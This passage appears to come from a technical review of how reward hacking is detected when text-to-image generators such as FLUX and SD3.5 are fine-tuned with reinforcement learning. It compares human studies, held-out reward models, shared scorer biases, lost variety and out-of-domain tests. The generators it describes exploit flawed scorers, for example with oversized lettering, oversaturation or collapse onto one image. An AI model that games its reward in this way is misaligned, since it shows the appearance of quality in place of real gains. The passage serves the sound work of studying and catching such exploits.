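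The same team also asked people to look for hacking directly. They trained three versions of FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with Direct-Align, one on the early, noisy part of sampling, one on the late part, and one on all of it. For each of 200 random prompts, annotators checked whether any version's image looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail, and marked the worst as hacked. They marked the version trained only on the late part, when fine texture forms, much more often than the others.

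This design works well for ranking the three versions but not for measuring how common hacking is. Annotators mark at most one of the three images, so a mild fault goes unmarked whenever another version looks worse. If all three versions had the same severe fault, the marks would be spread evenly and each would appear hacked a third of the time. The choices did not include the base model, so the marks don't show whether the best version was better or worse than it. The question also lists the faults to look for, which helps people find those but may draw their attention away from others, such as an extra person in the background.

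Wu and colleagues showed raters 360 samples, each pairing an image from DanceGRPO with one from their own method, RA-GRPO, in random order. Both methods had been used to train FLUX.1-dev. Raters preferred RA-GRPO in 73.12% of comparisons on text alignment, 69.35% on image quality and 67.91% on aesthetic preference. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 360, so at least some samples probably received several votes, but Wu and colleagues do not report the number of raters.

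A win rate near 70% over 360 comparisons is far from chance, which shows that people preferred RA-GRPO to DanceGRPO. The study left out the base model, FLUX.1-dev, so it doesn't show whether people preferred either method to it. If DanceGRPO damages the images, as Shen's raters suggest, people may have preferred RA-GRPO because it damages them less.

The accompanying text says that RA-GRPO's images look more natural "despite slightly lower reward scores", but RA-GRPO's average scores were higher than DanceGRPO's. It scored 0.378 against 0.359 on HPSv2.1, and 0.241 against 0.239 on PickScore when each was trained on that score. These averages show no trade-off between reward and appearance, so the remark may apply only to the printed examples.

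In their own evaluation of DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues used 240 in-house prompts for FLUX.1-dev and report that human artists consistently preferred the images made after training. They give the result as a chart. Shen's raters, in contrast, gave the trained version fewer Excellent grades than the base model.

The two results may both be right. Xue's artists chose between images, while Shen's annotators graded them on fixed scales, and a person can prefer the brighter of two pictures without calling it realistic. The rewards may also have differed. Shen's team trained on HPSv2.1 alone, while Xue's team recommends adding CLIP. If the artists saw images from that version, they judged a generator that had lost its oily look. Each team also ran its study on its own prompts and favoured its own method. An independent study in which the same raters judged the base model and both versions of DanceGRPO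 would separate these explanations.

The Arena leaderboard comes closer to an independent test. Visitors vote between images from two unidentified models, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. Ban and colleagues report ratings of 1,132.8 for the base model, FLUX.2-dev, 1,190.3 for their first-stage model and 1,202.1 for a final model that averages the weights of two training runs, with margins of error of about 14 points. With a lead of 69 points, the final model would be expected to win about 60% of votes against the base model.

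The first-stage model's 57.5-point lead implies a win rate of about 58%, even though the team's audit had found garbled text and photographic drift at that stage. A rare exploit barely changes an average preference or an average score. If people would otherwise choose the trained model 60% of the time but always reject it on the 2% of prompts where it inserts garbled text, its overall win rate falls only to 58.8%. The paper's other win rates, such as 64% for the first-stage model against its base, come from language models acting as judges, so they are not evidence of what human raters prefer.

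Human preference is also a noisy measure for any single picture. Shen's team cites earlier reports that annotators agreed on 65.7% of pairs in ImageReward's test set and 59.7% in HPSv2's data. Suppose each pair has one image that most people prefer, and that each rater picks it with the same probability. At 60% agreement, one rater would pick the popular image about 72% of the time, and a majority of five raters would do so about 87% of the time. Using five annotators per prompt therefore helps considerably, but it doesn't correct for qualities the question leaves out.

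None of these questions cover variety. Shen's annotators graded qualities of individual pictures, Wu's raters compared one image from each method, and Arena's visitors judge a pair of images from competing models. None of the studies describes showing raters several images from one generator for the same prompt, so the ratings, like single-image scores, can't show a loss of per-prompt variety. Xue's paper reports that artists preferred FLUX.1-dev's images after training, but also that different seeds had begun to give similar images.

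## Held-out reward models

Studies with human raters are slow and expensive, so most papers check their generators with held-out reward models, which score images for evaluation but not for training. A generator can raise its training reward by making better pictures or by exploiting flaws in the training scorer, but only better pictures should also raise the held-out scores. If the training reward goes up and the held-out scores rise or hold steady, researchers treat the gain as real.

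This inference works only if the held-out scorers are independent of the training reward, so that a trick that raises the reward does not also raise their scores. The scorers must also respond to the kind of harm that training caused, and a scorer can meet either condition without meeting the other.

The held-out scorers should also be independent of one another, so that several give more evidence than one. In the earlier example of a score that usually drops in hacked runs, a steady result lowered the chance of hacking from 50% to 10%. A second steady score of the same quality lowers it to about 1.2% if the two scorers err independently, but leaves it at 10% if they always move together. If a scorer shares the training reward's errors, hacking can raise its score, so a rise is not evidence against hacking.

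### Flow-GRPO with and without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on three rewards, with and without the KL penalty, and scored every version on DrawBench prompts. The task column gives each version's result on the trained task's test prompts, with the base model's in brackets.

| Training reward | Task result | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
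| none (base model) | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 (0.63) | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, penalty | 0.95 (0.63) | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 (0.59) | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text, penalty | 0.92 (0.59) | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 (21.72) | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
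| PickScore, penalty | 23.31 (21.72) | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Removing the penalty lowered all five DrawBench scores on the object and text tasks. GenEval training without it cut DeQA from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.44. GenEval accuracy was 0.95 with or without the penalty, so it did not reveal the decline. These drops are good evidence of reward hacking because the scorers have little in common with the training reward, and an image can satisfy an object detector without satisfying a model of human preference.

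PickScore training without the penalty gave the opposite result. All five scores ended above the base model's, with Aesthetic up from 5.39 to 6.15 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.24, although different seeds produced nearly identical pictures. The version with the penalty kept its variety. The collapsed generator scored 0.23 higher than that version on Aesthetic and 0.04 to 0.09 lower on DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, so these scores don't show which of the two collapsed. PickScore isn't a held-out score for this task, since it is the training reward on new prompts.

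The paper's appendix adds learning curves and more images but no measure of diversity, so readers can't tell how severe the collapse was or whether the penalty preserved all or only most of the base model's diversity.

In the two rows where GenEval and text training kept the penalty, the scores that ignore the prompt, Aesthetic and DeQA, fell slightly, by 0.01 to 0.14. The scores that use the prompt, ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward, all rose. Better prompt-following probably raised those three, and in a score that mixes adherence and appearance, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. The table has no margins of error, so the falls may be noise. Liu and colleagues write in their limitations that hacking still occurs occasionally for certain prompts, which an average would also hide.

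### Shared architecture, data and taste

Scorers can depend on each other because they use the same underlying network, learned from the same human choices, or reward the same look.

PickScore, HPSv2, Aesthetic and the CLIP score all depend on CLIP, so none of them can account for details that CLIP's features leave out. Ma and colleagues trained preference models built on different networks on their new dataset, HPDv3. On that dataset's test pairs, a CLIP version agreed with human preferences 63.5% of the time, against 76.9% for HPSv3, which uses the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B. PickScore and HPSv2, which were trained on other data, also reached only about 65%. The new data did not help a CLIP model much, which suggests that CLIP was the limit. Model size may matter as much as design, though, because a smaller version of Qwen2-VL reached only 66.3%.

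HPSv3 is only a partly independent check on HPSv2. It doesn't use CLIP, but its dataset, HPDv3, extends HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, by keeping its prompts and adding images from newer generators. Ma and colleagues also added about 58,000 real photographs, which they selected by running an Aesthetic predictor on candidates from the internet and keeping the top 10% in each category. The photographs make up only about 5% of the images, but selecting them this way gave the Aesthetic scorer's preferences some influence on what HPSv3 learned.

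Scorers can also reward the same look without sharing a network or a dataset. On the HPDv2 test set, the Aesthetic score agrees with human choices on 76.8% of pairs, even though it doesn't use the prompt. HPSv2, which was trained on HPDv2, reaches 83.3%. Much of what HPSv2 learned may therefore be general visual appeal, so a generator that raises HPSv2 by making more appealing images will probably raise Aesthetic too. On PickScore's test set, however, Aesthetic agrees with people only 56.8% of the time.

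Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. So if training on another scorer made pictures too bright, the ImageReward score might still go up, even though ImageReward has a different network and separate annotators.

Good reward models should agree on some things, such as scoring a sharp face above a smeared one, as most people would. When two models' scores rise together, the scores alone don't show whether the rise reflects a real improvement or a shared bias.

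### Training on one scorer and measuring with another

Training on one scorer and checking whether the other's scores change is a more direct test of how far the two depend on each other. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, did this for inpainting, the task of filling in a masked part of a picture. For each prompt and masked picture, they generated 16 candidates and used one reward model to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which moves it towards the best candidate and away from the worst without using a reward computed during training.

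They also asked GPT-4 to grade the results out of 100 for aesthetics, structure and match with the prompt. The table shows how each score changed for BrushNet, a diffusion model, on the BrushBench benchmark. The last column is a control in which the team chose the pairs at random.

| Evaluator | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on PickScore | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | +0.309 | −0.187 | −0.008 |
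| PickScore | +0.004 | +0.121 | −0.003 |
| Aesthetic | +0.051 | +0.029 | −0.001 |
| ImageReward | +0.173 | +0.176 | −0.032 |
| HPSv3 | +0.230 | +0.001 | −0.011 |
| GPT-4 | +0.52 | +3.34 | −0.21 |

HPSv2 and PickScore both use CLIP, but training on PickScore lowered HPSv2 scores, and training on HPSv2 left PickScore almost unchanged. HPSv3, which uses a different network, rose clearly after training on HPSv2 but not after training on PickScore. In this experiment, shared data seems to have mattered more than shared architecture.

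On HPSv3 and Aesthetic, BrushNet trained on HPSv2 looks better than BrushNet trained on PickScore, but GPT-4's grades strongly favoured the PickScore version. GPT-4's grade for the HPSv2 version rose by only 0.52, while random pairs changed the grade by 0.21 and the baseline's grade has a margin of about 0.4. A held-out scorer could also wrongly suggest hacking. When BrushNet was trained on PickScore, its HPSv2 score fell, although its GPT-4 grade rose more than after training on any other scorer in the study. GPT-4 is also an automatic judge and may have its own biases, so this disagreement is weaker evidence than a human study would be.

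The results were different for FLUX.1 Fill, an inpainting model that uses flow matching. Training on either scorer also raised the other's score, and PickScore rose slightly more after training on HPSv2 than after training on PickScore itself. This time GPT-4 preferred the model trained on HPSv2. Whether two scorers look independent or closely linked can therefore depend on the base model.

Yuan and colleagues attribute these results to the reward models' biases in brightness, composition and colour. In their pictures, HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright light, crowded compositions and vivid colours, while PickScore gives higher scores to dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. They asked GPT-4 to grade each attribute separately. With BrushNet, training on HPSv2 gave 79.2 for brightness, 83.0 for composition and 81.3 for colour, against 73.5, 75.0 and 70.6 for PickScore. With FLUX.1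 Fill, none of the gaps exceeded 1.2 points. BrushNet's pictures are already vivid, so training on HPSv2 made them too vivid, while FLUX.1 Fill's are plain and benefited from the same change.

The team traced the biases to the human choices used to train the scorers. It sampled 1,000 pairs from each dataset and had GPT-4 grade the winning and losing pictures. In HPDv2, winners scored higher than losers by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, no gap was larger than 0.25. These results explain HPSv2's bias well but PickScore's less well, because with gaps near zero PickScore should be indifferent to brightness rather than prefer dim pictures. The comparison of trained models has no untrained baseline, so PickScore may be close to neutral and only seem to prefer dim pictures when compared with HPSv2.

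Other teams describe PickScore's bias differently. Ma and colleagues used PickScore to choose the best image over several rounds of refinement and got oversaturated images. Wu's team trained FLUX.1-dev on it and got images that were too dark. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the generator and on how strongly the process optimises the score. It is therefore risky to use two scorers with supposedly opposite biases as checks on each other.

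The clearest sign of shared bias came when Yuan and colleagues increased the amount of preference data, using HPSv2 to choose the pairs. As the data grew, the Aesthetic, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore scores all improved, but GPT-4's grade dropped markedly in the later stages. Three of those four scorers had no part in choosing the pairs, so their agreement would usually have counted as good evidence against hacking.

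### GARDO's auxiliary scorers

Sometimes a scorer that a paper lists as held out had a role in training. He and colleagues apply the KL penalty only to images whose training reward looks suspicious, and they use Aesthetic and ImageReward to find them. For an image $x$, they compute

$$U(x) = w\big(\tilde R(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(\text{Aesthetic}(x)\big) + w\big(\text{ImageReward}(x)\big)\Big]$$

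where $\tilde R$ is the training reward and $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats on a given score. Suppose the batch has 100 images and the training reward is text rendering. An image that beats 90 others on the reward, 20 on Aesthetic and 10 on ImageReward gets $U = 0.90 - 0.15 = 0.75$. One that beats 90, 80 and 84 gets 0.08. At the start of training, the 10% of images with the highest $U$ receive the penalty and the rest train freely. The method adjusts the 10% as training goes on.

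He and colleagues list five scorers as "unseen" in their results, including Aesthetic and ImageReward. Training never maximizes either of these two scores, as they stress, but it does respond to both because it penalizes images that these scorers rank low.

Aesthetic and ImageReward have more influence once the generator has learned the task. If 95 of the 100 images get full marks, each of those beats only the other five on the training reward, so $w(\tilde R)$ is 0.05 for all 95. Any difference in $U$ among them then comes from Aesthetic and ImageReward alone, and the images those two models rank lowest get most of the penalty.

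After GenEval training, the two auxiliary scorers used in training, Aesthetic and ImageReward, ended slightly above the base model, while PickScore and HPSv3, which were not used, ended slightly below it. These small differences could be chance, but steering training with Aesthetic and ImageReward would produce the same pattern. The CLIP score rose, although it was not used in training either. A stricter test would repeat the run with a different pair of auxiliary scorers and check whether Aesthetic and ImageReward still end above the base model.

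A similar leak can occur without any formula if researchers try several penalty weights and keep the one with the best held-out scores, because this selects the generator on those scores. Liu and colleagues say they chose their weight to keep the divergence from the base model small and nearly constant, a criterion that doesn't involve the DrawBench scores.

### Why average scores cannot register lost variety

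Independence would not have helped with the collapse under PickScore. Suppose a generator makes images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for one prompt $c$ from different seeds, and researchers evaluate them with $K$ scorers $s_1, \dots, s_K$. Each scorer rates one image at a time, and the paper reports the averages:

$$\bar s_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_k(x_i, c), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

Suppose the $N$ images differ in content but each scorer gives all of them the same score. Replacing them all with copies of $x_1$ removes the variety but changes none of the $K$ averages, because every term in the sum for scorer $k$ is still $s_k(x_1, c)$.

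Images rarely tie on every scorer, so a collapse onto one image $x^*$ can raise or lower the averages. The average for scorer $k$ becomes $s_k(x^*, c)$. But $N$ different images with the same scores as $x^*$ would give the same averages, so the change reflects how well $x^*$ scores, not whether the images resemble each other. This is true for every scorer, so adding more doesn't help, however independent they are.

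For example, suppose four images have these scores:

| Image | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| C | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| D | 6.0 | 1.2 |

The averages are 6.0 for Aesthetic and 1.2 for ImageReward. If the generator collapses onto C, neither average changes. If it collapses onto A, Aesthetic rises by 0.2 and ImageReward falls by 0.2, which a reader would take for a mixed change in quality.

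In the earlier example of four pictures, collapsing onto the best one raised the average reward. The same can happen with several scorers, because a generator that repeats only the image with the highest weighted total never lowers the average total, whatever the weights.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the evaluation scorers overlap with PickScore, which may explain why the evaluation scores rose so much. Scorers that had nothing in common with PickScore would have measured picture quality better, but they would still have missed the loss of variety across seeds. In a run reported by He and colleagues, all five outside scorers rated the final model above the base model, while a separate measure of variety fell by a third.

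The human choices behind these scorers have the same gap, because each label records which picture won but not whether the generator would make nearly the same picture again. This is also true of the data Ma and colleagues took from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, where each user picked a favourite from four images.

The proof concerns average scores, and the individual scores contain a little more information. If all the seeds for a prompt give the same picture, their scores are identical and the spread within the prompt is zero. Researchers who already have several seeds per prompt could report this spread with almost no extra work. A small spread would only hint at lost diversity, because the spread also shrinks when a generator becomes reliably good. With GenEval, for example, four quite different pictures that all show the right objects get the same score.

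### What disagreement between scorers can flag

Defenders of held-out scorers can accept all this and reply that the scorers are there to catch exploitation in single images, which they often do well. In Flow-GRPO's object and text runs without the penalty, all five held-out scores fell. In examples from He and colleagues, images that their formula flagged during training had high training rewards and very low scores from outside scorers. The method needs no human labels and, unlike an average, identifies individual images.

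Most held-out scores also rank whole generators in much the same order as people do. Ma and colleagues compared automatic and human rankings on a scale where 1 means identical order. The CLIP score reached only 0.30, but Aesthetic reached 0.76, ImageReward 0.77, PickScore 0.81, HPSv2 0.87 and HPSv3 0.94. This agreement is much better than the scorers' accuracy on single pairs would suggest. But the generators in that comparison come from different families and vary widely in quality. The versions of a generator before and after reinforcement learning are more alike, and the later one has trained on a scorer that may be related to the evaluator. HPSv2 also gave identical scores to three of the stronger generators, so it may not separate generators of similar quality.

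Disagreement between scorers is therefore a useful warning, but agreement does not rule out hacking. Yuan and colleagues built an ensemble that ranks the candidate images under each reward model and averages the ranks, so an image has to score well with most of the models to win. The ensemble's results for brightness, composition and colour fell between those for HPSv2 and PickScore, as expected if opposite biases partly cancel. But averaging can't remove a bias that most of the scorers share, and when the team studied the ensemble further, it found that hacking still occurred. It then proposed a version that calibrates the scorers against each other.

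Changing the prompt given to a scorer can also make it more sensitive to a particular harm. Shen and colleagues evaluated models with the same kind of paired score that SRPO trains on, which is the HPSv2.1 score with "Realistic photo" before the prompt minus the score with "CG Render" before it. After DanceGRPO training on FLUX.1-dev, the ordinary HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.289 to 0.297, while the difference fell from 0.463 to 0.414. Their human raters also reported a drop in realism. The check failed for ReFL, where the difference rose slightly, to 0.470, although raters gave its images fewer Excellent grades for realism than the base model's.

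For a generator trained on human preference, a rule-based test like GenEval is probably the most independent check. In the same comparison by Shen and colleagues, the GenEval score fell from 0.678 to 0.585 after DanceGRPO training, even though the quality and preference scores rose. Flow-GRPO's table has no GenEval or text accuracy scores for the generators trained on PickScore. Those scores would have shown whether the collapsed generator could still count objects and spell, but they would have missed the collapse itself because they are averages over images scored one at a time.

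## Quality scores on prompts outside the training task

Training can weaken a generator's abilities outside the training task, but scores from a held-out scorer will fall only if the prompts require those abilities. Researchers therefore test these generators on prompts of a different kind from those used in training.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar scorers

Papers use "out-of-domain" or "out-of-distribution" to describe either the prompts or the scorers in such tests. In Flow-GRPO's quality tests, the prompts are unfamiliar because a generator trained on counting objects is tested on DrawBench's general prompts. He and colleagues use "o.o.d." for scorers, meaning reward models that training does not maximize. They also use DrawBench, so both the prompts and the scorers in their tests are unfamiliar.

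A researcher can change the prompts and the scorer separately, which gives four tests. For a generator that trained on PickScore or GenEval, they look like this:

| Prompts | Training reward as scorer | Another scorer |
|---|---|---|
| from the training task | GenEval accuracy on new GenEval prompts | UnifiedReward on GenEval prompts |
| of another kind | PickScore on DrawBench prompts | DeQA on DrawBench prompts |

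GenEval accuracy on new GenEval prompts shows whether training reached its target, but exploiting the object detector would also raise it. PickScore on DrawBench prompts shows whether a gain extends beyond the training prompts, but the gain may come from an exploit that also works on the new prompts. In Flow-GRPO, the generator that lost its variety when trained on PickScore also scored higher on PickScore with DrawBench prompts. UnifiedReward on GenEval prompts can reveal damage to the kind of picture the generator trained on, and DeQA on DrawBench prompts can reveal lost skills or a change in general style.

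### What DrawBench leaves out

DrawBench has 200 prompts in 11 categories. He and colleagues generate four images for each prompt, or 800 per generator. The benchmark's breadth makes it a sensible test for forgetting.

Average quality scores on prompts outside the training task are a poor way to look for exploits that depend on that task. A generator that has learned to fill the frame with lettering may do so only when a prompt asks for lettering. Suppose 20 of the 200 prompts ask for it, and training lowers DeQA by half a point on those and leaves the rest unchanged. The average would fall by only 0.05, from 4.07 to 4.02 in Flow-GRPO's table, which most readers would call stable.

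Liu and colleagues computed their quality scores only on DrawBench. They report task accuracy and sample pictures for the object and text prompts. But people who choose a generator for its spelling will mostly ask it for posters and signs, so the quality of those pictures matters most to them.

### Oversized text and the corrected score

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, measured quality on the same kind of prompts as the training task's. They trained FLUX.1-dev on the text-rendering and GenEval rewards with Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and their method, GDRO, which learns from groups of images generated in advance. The text-rendering prompts describe whole scenes, such as a highway with a billboard that reads "gas next exit 2 miles", in front of rolling hills.

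With Flow-GRPO, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.95, but the lettering grew until it crowded out the scene. In one case, a giant banner replaced a map entirely. After GenEval training, many images lost detail and looked almost like flat drawings.

In one example, GDRO produced slanted text that people could read correctly, but the text-recognition software gave it only 0.50. Flow-GRPO's version had large, upright letters and scored 1.0. This suggests that training favours bigger, straighter letters because the software reads them more easily, even when the spelling is already correct.

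Wang, Chen and colleagues then showed 21 people 20 sets of four images, which gave 420 votes on each question. Each set had one image from the base model, one from GDRO, and one from each of two versions of Flow-GRPO, with text accuracies of 0.87 and 0.95. On text accuracy, 83% of votes were for a tie among the three trained versions, so people mostly couldn't see Flow-GRPO's gain from 0.87 to 0.95. On general quality, the base model got 33% of the votes, GDRO 34%, the earlier Flow-GRPO version 18% and the later one 8%. The study used only 20 prompts, but the gap in quality votes between Flow-GRPO and the other two models is wide.

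To follow the damage automatically, they used UnifiedReward, which here gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for alignment with the prompt, coherence and style. For the text task they averaged the three into $\hat u$ and combined it with the training reward $r$:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat u - 3) + 0.2$$

The main part of the formula multiplies the reward by how far the quality score is above 3, so lower quality discounts the reward. The 0.2 only makes the curves easier to draw.

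| Generator | Text accuracy | Alignment | Coherence | Style | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base model) | 0.584 | 3.257 | 3.762 | 3.258 | 0.449 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.871 | 3.288 | 3.734 | 3.177 | 0.548 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.954 | 3.116 | 3.714 | 3.053 | 0.481 |
| GDRO, step 300 | 0.872 | 3.276 | 3.743 | 3.237 | 0.570 |

At step 160, Flow-GRPO's three quality scores average 3.400. Subtracting 3 leaves 0.400, multiplying by 0.871 gives 0.348, and adding 0.2 gives 0.548. At step 400 the average is 3.295, which leaves 0.295, and the result is 0.481. The reward rose by 9% between the two steps, but the factor that multiplies it fell by 26%, so the corrected score fell. (For GDRO, the formula gives 0.565 from the listed scores, slightly below the 0.570 in the paper. GDRO still comes out highest.)

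The discount is fairly mild. The step-400 generator, which raters chose least often for quality, still has a higher corrected score than the base model, which they chose four times as often. The result also depends on the constant 3, which Wang, Chen and colleagues chose because $\hat u$ mostly falls between 3 and 4. If they had subtracted 2 instead, the corrected score would have risen from 1.420 at step 160 to 1.435 at step 400. They place the start of Flow-GRPO's hacking at the peak of its corrected score, so that point depends partly on the constant.

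Wang, Chen and colleagues left alignment out of the average for GenEval. GenEval prompts don't mention backgrounds or other details, so an image can lose them and still match its prompt perfectly. Alignment rose from 3.297 for the base model to 3.446 for the most heavily hacked generator. Between steps 680 and 920, the corrected score fell from 0.476 to 0.464, but it would have risen slightly, from 0.507 to 0.509, if alignment had been included. Their reason for leaving it out is sound, but they knew from other evidence that the images were getting worse. A researcher who relied on the automatic score alone might not have known which parts to drop.

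UnifiedReward also has the bias towards dark images that Wang, Li and colleagues found, so a generator that drifted towards darkness might receive little or no discount. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected score can't capture the degree of hacking precisely. Their description of the Flow-GRPO baseline doesn't state a weight for the KL penalty, so the results may not apply to generators trained with that penalty.

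### Whether scorers respond to defects

DrawBench averages and corrected scores are useful only if the scorers give lower marks to flawed images. Hong and colleagues tested this after training Janus-Pro, the autoregressive generator mentioned earlier, on four different rewards:

- HPS alone.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects.
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
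- HPS and the detector together.

They trained the one-billion-parameter version for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight scores along the way. Training mostly improved the scores closest to the reward. Training on ORM raised the ORM score while HPS, Aesthetic and DeQA fell, the same pattern as with the detector. Under HPS, the HPS and Aesthetic scores rose while the scores for correct objects and agreement with the prompt dropped. The metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of the HPS run. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (which measures how well an image matches its prompt) did not rise consistently under any reward.

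Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated. Trends were similar with a version of Janus-Pro seven times as large.

Hong's team ran the direct test on the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images described earlier. The full results cover five more scorers, including MANIQA, which estimates image quality without using the prompt, and the team's own ArtifactReward.

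| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

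Accuracy counts a tie as half, so scorers that behave quite differently can have similar accuracy. HPS and DeQA never tied, and their choices were no better than chance. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, but when its scores differed, it favoured the clean image 78% of the time. UnifiedReward also favoured the clean image in 78% of the pairs it did not tie. The detector and UnifiedReward respond to some defects but miss many.

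MANIQA scored the flawed images higher even more often than Aesthetic did, with 80 correct choices out of 202 against Aesthetic's 84. Random guessing would typically give within about 7 of 101 correct choices, so chance is an unlikely explanation, at least for MANIQA. The flawed images may have been more vivid or elaborate, but the counts don't show why they scored higher.

In one pair of images from the paper, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS and ORM both scored the flawed image above the clean one. HPS gave the flawed image 0.290 and the clean one 0.227, and ORM gave them 1.0 and 0.60. The detector gave both images 0.9. If a generator made both images in one group, HPS and ORM would each push it towards the flawed one, and the detector would not push it either way.

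### A scorer for artifacts

Hong's team built ArtifactReward to fill this gap. It shows an image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and asks whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.75.

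The wording of the question matters, so the team optimized it automatically on about 200 labelled samples. The procedure starts with a simple question, collects images for which the answer is wrong, and has a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the question. The procedure then keeps the versions that best predict the labels and repeats. One resulting question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

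ArtifactReward's accuracy of 0.80 on the pairs is much higher than that of the other scorers, but it may be too high. The paper does not describe the labelled samples and the 202 test pairs as separate sets. If they overlap, the question was partly tuned on the test data, an advantage the other scorers did not have.

Adding ArtifactReward to training raised the realism scores GPT-4o gave to images on WISE, under every reward and for both sizes of Janus-Pro.

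| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | With ArtifactReward | Realism, 7B model | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Every reward raised the small model's realism, but HPS and the detector each lowered the large model's realism. As with DanceGRPO, a flawed reward helped a weak base model and harmed a stronger one, so testing on a weak model can miss reward hacking that would appear in a stronger one.

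Adding ArtifactReward often lowered aesthetic scores. For the small model trained on HPS, the score on WISE fell from 0.612 to 0.547, which the team attributes to less exaggerated colour. The realism gains also depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, a vision-language model like the one inside ArtifactReward, so the two may rate realism similarly.

### From Janus-Pro to flow generators

Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of tokens, choosing each one based on the ones before it, whereas a flow generator turns noise into an image along a velocity field. Reinforcement learning therefore changes a different process in Janus-Pro, and some of the study's findings carry over to flow generators better than others.

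The results of the pair test carry over best to flow generators, because the scorers rate only finished images. If a flow generator produces the same malformed tennis racket, HPS and DeQA will probably score it as unreliably as they did in the test. But flow generators may make different mistakes. Their damage is often noise, blurred backgrounds or lost detail, while most of the test pairs have structural faults.

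Scores outside the reward's own family can also fall in flow generators. When He and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on text rendering without the KL penalty, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but GenEval accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and HPSv3 from 9.70 to 8.11. With Flow-GRPO's penalty, scores on DrawBench mostly held up or rose. Hong's runs can't be used to estimate how often hacking occurs in flow generators or after how many steps it starts, because the networks, training methods and sampling randomness all differ.

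### Tests of other abilities

Researchers can also check whether a generator has kept or gained skills it did not train on. A generator that has learned to count should draw the right number of new kinds of objects, while one that has only learned a trick that works on its training prompts may not.

Liu and colleagues tested their GenEval-trained generator on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects and properties. Its objects and relationships differ substantially from those in the training data. The scores for SD3.5-M before and after training were as follows:

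| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Position in the picture plane (2D) | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth (3D) | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Non-spatial relationships | 0.315 | 0.320 |

Position in the picture plane improved most, which fits the training, since GenEval rewards correct positions. Texture was the only category to fall, by 0.01. GenEval tests neither texture nor shape, so some forgetting of texture is plausible, but shape improved. The scores come without margins of error, so the fall in texture may be noise.

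One generator trained on 60 classes of objects and was tested on 20 others. Its overall accuracy on the new classes rose from 0.64 to 0.90, compared with 0.63 to 0.95 on the standard test, and its counting accuracy on them rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Another generator trained on prompts for two to four objects, and its accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Memorizing the training prompts can't explain these large gains on objects and counts that weren't in the training.

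The gains are weaker evidence that the models are not exploiting the scorer. The tests with new objects and higher counts use GenEval's scoring, so a trick that causes detection errors for a bear might also cause them for an object outside the training set. T2I-CompBench++ has its own scoring, but Wang, Li and colleagues note that widely used benchmarks for such prompts rely on CLIP or object detection, and so may overlap with the training rewards.

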